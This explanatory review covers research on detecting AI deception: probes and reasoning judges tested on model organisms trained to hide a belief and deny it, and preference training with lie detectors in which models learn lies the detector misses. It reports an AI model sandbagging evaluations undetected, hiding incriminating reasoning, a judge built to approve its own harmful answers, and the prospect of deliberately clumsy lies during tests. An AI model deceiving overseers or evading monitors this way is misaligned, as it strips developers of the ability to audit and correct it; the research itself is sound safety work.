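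They tested four detectors. The first was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the suspect model's reasoning and answer and judged whether it had lied. The second was Apollo's probe, and the third was Pacchiardi's method of asking unrelated questions. The fourth was a new probe that reads the suspect model's activations as it answers yes or no to the question "did you lie?"

For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These results suggest that detection does not get harder as models improve, but they cover only models that were following an instruction to lie.

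The 13 model organisms had no such instruction. To make them, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt describing a secret, recorded how a Qwen model behaved under it, had another model clean up the transcripts, and trained the Qwen model on the cleaned transcripts without the prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". If the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then says it has no information. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gender organisms acted on the secret in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, higher rates than earlier organisms of this type had shown.

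On these models, the three detectors that don't read reasoning did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still has an AUROC of 0.75, which means it tends to score lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat is useless here. Apollo's released code had also set the threshold for the original result using individual tokens instead of whole responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught on Apollo's roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

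Training seems to explain only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified model the gender secret in a prompt, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still performed near chance, so both methods seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

### Why the reasoning judge did better

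The judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far higher than the other detectors. This score is partly an artefact of how the organisms were trained. To make sure that they really held their secret beliefs, the researchers removed training transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, so the organisms learned to write down the evidence that the judge uses. In the three settings where Wang and colleagues could turn reasoning on, showing it to a judge raised AUROC by only about 0.02 on average.

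Judges that read a model's reasoning may also find less evidence in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. Probes are an obvious candidate, so their failure on the model organisms matters more.

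### Larger probes and more varied lies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) made that failure look less general. The team trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a lie. They made most of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation. Their largest probe is a small network that combines activations from six layers of the model and many tokens, whereas the probes in the UK study used activations from a single layer.

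Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI report that their probes are highly effective in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. In one test, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them does have it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and no one could tell from the visible answers which model is lying. The probe separated the lies from the truthful denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

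The probes could also distinguish transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. This makes it less likely that the first result came from the probes picking up some other difference between the two models. They also detected lies that widely used open-weight models tell about politically sensitive topics under pressure. Researchers had not built those models to lie for a test, so they are closer to the cases that matter.

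A probe's training data can determine whether it works at all. A probe fitted only on cases in which a model answers truthfully has no way to separate the true answer from the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an artificial task in which probes fitted this way scored near zero on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases had an AUROC of 1.000. This is a small-scale example of ELK's equal-loss problem, and adding deceptive cases solved it because the experimenters knew which answers were false.

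### Proving a belief in order to test a detector

All these tests need evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds: the conversation itself clearly establishes the fact, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The last two are already ways of finding out that a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity, because one has to detect a lie before one can use it to test a lie detector. Tests can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes. These may well be easier to catch than other lies, which would make the scores too high by an unknown amount. Mistaken labels can make the scores too low, since even a perfect detector would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

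Cooney and colleagues give two further reasons their test results may not apply to real models. First, a capable model might notice that researchers are testing a lie detector and deliberately tell clumsy lies during the test and subtler ones later. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this for lie detectors, though other researchers have seen models behave strategically in evaluations. Second, a research team has far less computing power and data than a company training a frontier model, so its model organisms face weaker pressure to lie well. Training model organisms against the detector might compensate for this, but Cooney and colleagues did not try it.

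### What an unflagged denial is worth

Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, and the detector doesn't flag the denial. Let *G* mean that the model believes it has the goal, and *N* that there is no flag. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the goal is there anyway:

P(*G* | *N*) = P(*N* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*N* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*N* | not *G*) P(not *G*)]

Here P(*N* | *G*) is the share of lies that the detector misses, and P(*N* | not *G*) is the share of honest denials that it labels honest. If the goal had a prior probability of 0.5 and the detector has the same error rate *e* for lies and honest denials, the formula reduces to 0.5*e* / [0.5*e* + 0.5(1 − *e*)] = *e*, which is one minus the balanced accuracy.

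| Detector and test | Balanced accuracy | Remaining probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer detector without reasoning, prompted lies, GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| Reasoning judge, model organisms | 0.82 | 18% |
| "Did you lie?" probe, model organisms | 0.65 | 35% |

Cooney and colleagues give an example of a useful claim, that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal to "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of its developers' control. None of the three detectors reaches that threshold, though the FAR.AI probe comes close in its test of identical denials. It missed 6% of the lies and passed 97% of the honest denials, so if lies and honest denials were equally common, the probability that a denial it passed was a lie would be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.97), or 5.8%.

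The chance that a model has a hidden goal after an unflagged denial depends heavily on the chance assumed beforehand. If that was only 10%, an unflagged denial lowers it to 5.6% even with the detector whose accuracy is 0.65, but most of the confidence then comes from the assumption. The result also depends on the detector's threshold. If that detector kept the same balanced accuracy with a false positive rate of 1%, it would miss 69% of lies. With even prior odds, an unflagged denial would then leave a 41% chance of a hidden goal, so a threshold that reduces false alarms also makes an unflagged denial less informative.

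These figures hold only if the error rates measured in a test carry over to the model in question. On Qwen 3.5 27B, Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 for prompted lies, which by the same calculation would leave a 5% chance of a hidden goal. On the organisms made from that model and its successor, its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, which would leave a 48% chance.

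## Training models with lie detectors, 2025 to 2026

The detectors described so far check models after training. A developer could also use a detector during training to make the model more honest. Raters reward whatever looks right to them, so training can make pleasing falsehoods more common. A detector could flag these falsehoods for the raters.

A model trained against a lie detector can avoid being flagged either by telling the truth or by telling only lies that the detector misses, and training rewards both. In the second case, the developer ends up with a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works on it. FAR.AI, a research organisation that has studied this question since 2025, accepts in its newsletter *The Deception Problem* (2026) that models optimised directly against a monitor can learn to evade it.

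### Two labellers and a probe

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. Their procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), assumes two sources of ratings. An expensive labeller investigates each answer thoroughly and strongly prefers the truth. A cheap labeller cannot spot the deception and prefers the lie, because a deceptive answer can report success where a truthful one would report failure.

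Expensive labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on that set. The probe then scores the other answers. Those it flags as deceptive go to the expensive labellers, and the rest go to cheap ones. The developer trains the model on the labellers' preferences, and the probe affects the model only through those preferences.

Lie detectors are attractive for training because they reduce the need for expensive labels. In a talk on the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025), Cundy estimates that checking one coding agent's transcript closely could cost thousands of dollars. Suppose a developer has 120,000 answers and one in ten is a lie. Finding 300 lies to train a probe to detect them takes about 3,000 expensive labels. A probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% then flags another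 15,000 answers for checking, bringing the total to 18,000. The probe catches 80% of the lies, whereas checking 18,000 answers at random would catch 15%.

For their experiments, Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt containing facts, followed by a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions that usage is up 12%.

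### What the labels reward

No person chose between the answers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

P(lie preferred) = exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) / [exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>)]

An unflagged lie has a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a flagged lie −1. An unflagged lie therefore beats the truth with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 73%, and a flagged lie with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e) ≈ 12%. The paper mistakenly gives 5% for the flagged lie. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's own summary, gives the truth an 88% chance of beating a flagged lie, which matches the formula.

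At a true positive rate of 99%, a lie wins 0.99 × 11.9% + 0.01 × 73%, or about 12.5% of comparisons. A perfect detector would lower this only to 11.9%, so missed lies hardly affect the average win rate. But they still give the model an incentive to lie, because an undetected lie gets a higher reward than the truth.

By the same formula, the truthful response wins most comparisons when the true positive rate is above about 38%. So even a poor detector should push a model towards honesty if the model could not learn which lies escape detection. Whether it can learn this depends partly on the training method.

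Cundy and Gleave compared two methods on small Llama models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new answers to each question. A reward model trained to predict the labellers' preferences scores these answers, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows three training runs of the 8-billion-parameter model alongside the share of comparisons that lies should win according to the formula.

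| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Comparisons won by lies | Lies told by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first run, most of the comparisons favored the truthful answer, but the model still learned to lie almost every time. GRPO scores each answer the model tries separately, so the model can learn which lies earn a high score. DPO shows the model only one fixed pair of answers per question, and the results suggest that the model mostly learns how often lies are preferred overall.

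The detector's accuracy also determines how many undetected lies the model can learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs used for preference training, a detector with a true positive rate of 70% misses 17,550 lies, while one with a rate of 99% misses 585. The model lied in about 22% of its answers before training. Training with the more accurate detector lowered that rate, while training with the weaker one raised it substantially.

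### Limiting drift, and what remains afterwards

The other main condition for honesty is that the model stays close to its starting point. GRPO maximises *R* − *βD*, where *R* is the reward model's score and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient *β* sets the penalty per unit of divergence. If an unflagged lie scores one point more than the truth, learning to tell it increases *R* − *βD* as long as the extra divergence is below 1/*β*. That limit is 10 at *β* = 0.1, the usual setting in these experiments, and 2 at *β* = 0.5.

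*Avoiding AI Deception* varied *β*, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the lie detector had a true positive rate of about 68%, raising *β* from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a true positive rate of about 90%, *β* mattered much less. The penalty protects honesty only if the starting model is honest, because it discourages change in any direction.

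Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, but a 99% rate on their data came with a false positive rate of more than 10%. If one answer in ten were a lie, a detector with those rates would send at least 19% of all answers to the expensive labeller, and nearly half of those would be honest.

Even when training makes a model mostly honest, the detector misses almost all of the remaining lies at the threshold used in training. An unflagged answer is therefore about as likely to be a lie as any other answer from the model. A developer who also wants to audit the model needs a separate monitor that was not used in training, as Cundy and Gleave also recommend.

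### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In early 2026 FAR.AI announced in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it was scaling up its oversight methods and planned to release honesty-tuned versions of leading open-weight models. In July, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) published the scaling results in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion, keeping the divergence from the starting model near 0.15 throughout. At a true positive rate of 99%, the share of Llama answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

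This encouraging result doesn't show that larger models are worse at evading detectors, because they were also more honest before this training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they made things up, while the largest gave them less than 20% of the time. With weaker detectors, larger reward models were better at learning the labellers' preference for unflagged lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the larger models' more honest starting points made up for this. The result for the largest model is also less certain, because they trained it only once at each detector setting, compared with three times for the smaller Llama models.

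A variant called SOLiD-Defer stops using the expensive labeller once the probe is ready. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not the answer is deceptive. If the probe wrongly flags the truthful answer and misses the lie, the simulated labeller prefers the lie 95% of the time. Even so, the variant did about as well as the full procedure. With good detectors, both left roughly 10–20% of answers deceptive and undetected. Cundy and Gleave had seen deception rise again when the variant used very sensitive detectors, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not, even with a false positive rate of about 50%. They have no tested explanation for the difference.

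False positive rates were high when the detector's training data differed from the task. Probes that read Qwen models' activations, trained on MASK and applied to DolusChat, wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a true positive rate of 90%. Probes trained on answers written by other models also did badly on answers in the tested model's own style. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they flagged more than half of the truthful answers at the most sensitive settings. Models trained with the MASK probes still ended up about as honest, so the main drawback was wasted labelling, which could cancel the saving that makes the method attractive.

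### Lies that nobody requested or can check

Smith and colleagues doubt that success on instructed deception will carry over to more powerful models that deceive of their own accord. An appendix to the scaling study gives this doubt some support. To collect deceptive answers in a model's own words, the researchers usually had to tell it to deceive, but some answers were deceptive without such an instruction. The probes scored instructed lies above truthful answers to the same question at least 90% of the time, compared with 53% to 72% for uninstructed lies, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

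If labellers preferred these lies as strongly as the Bradley-Terry simulation assumes, a true positive rate of 9% would let a lie win 68% of comparisons, so the labels would favour lying on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies were subtle and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answers did. Some of them may not be lies. Even so, a true positive rate of 99% on lies that researchers requested is weak evidence about the rate on lies that a model tells without being asked to.

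The experiments are even further from the case where a model knows more than its overseers. In DolusChat, the system prompt establishes what is true, so anyone who reads the whole conversation can find the lie. The simulated expensive labeller always knows which answer is deceptive, but nobody could know this for questions beyond human knowledge. A developer would have to train the probe on lies that people can check and hope that it generalised to lies they can't, which is the central problem in ELK.

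The probe also reads the activations of the original model as it processes an answer, not those of the trained model that wrote it. Retraining the probe on the trained model's activations made no meaningful difference on DolusChat, where both models have access to the relevant facts. But if a model learned something during training that the original model did not know, and then lied about it, the original model's activations might contain no sign that the answer was false.

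### FAR.AI's case and the workshop's doubts

FAR.AI's deception team argues for more work on tools that read a model's internals in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026). The team worries most about a misaligned model that deceives its testers and does harm after release. With reliable lie detection, developers could find the problem during testing, change the training and try again.

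The main alternative is to have a second model read the first one's output, but the second model has to be capable and trustworthy. To show what could go wrong, the team built a model that judged the safety of other models' answers accurately but always approved its own answers that helped with bioweapons. A weaker monitor may be more trustworthy but easier to fool. If a model has a hidden goal and always denies it, its output may also contain nothing for any monitor to find. A simple probe cannot collude because it has no goals, and it does not require a second model as capable as the first.

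The team accepts that a probe may pick up the wrong feature, and that monitors built on language models may handle unfamiliar cases better because they have more world knowledge. Its boldest claim is that ordinary training is less likely to teach models to evade probes than to evade monitors that read text. It argues that models depend on their internal representations for their other abilities, and that training puts less direct pressure on those representations than on the output. The results with accurate detectors fit this view. However, in the run with a true positive rate of 57%, a probe that influenced only the labels still produced a model that lied 93% of the time. The team writes that the research is not yet ready for using detectors to align models.

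About 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organisations had discussed these questions at FAR.AI's workshop in February 2026. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that anyone testing a detector should explain how they know a model is lying. The group that discussed datasets gave low ratings to transcripts of simple instructed deception, which are similar to DolusChat's data. It preferred contests in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without triggering another team's monitor.

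Instead of FAR.AI's near-term strategy, another group favoured keeping models' written reasoning informative and limiting how much models can work out without writing it down. The participants also disagreed about model size. One group thought a test on a 2-billion-parameter model was "likely useless", while others would still have found a result at 7 billion useful. Seven people wanted to require researchers to state their intended balance between missed lies and false alarms, five thought this was only desirable, and two thought it was neither necessary nor desirable.

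A majority voted to drop only one proposal, that researchers should document how well a detector works when someone trains a model against it. Two participants wanted to require this, five thought it desirable and nine voted for neither. Many considered it a major research question in its own right and too much to ask of every paper on a new detector. One participant suggested that researchers at least state whether they claim their method is safe to train against.
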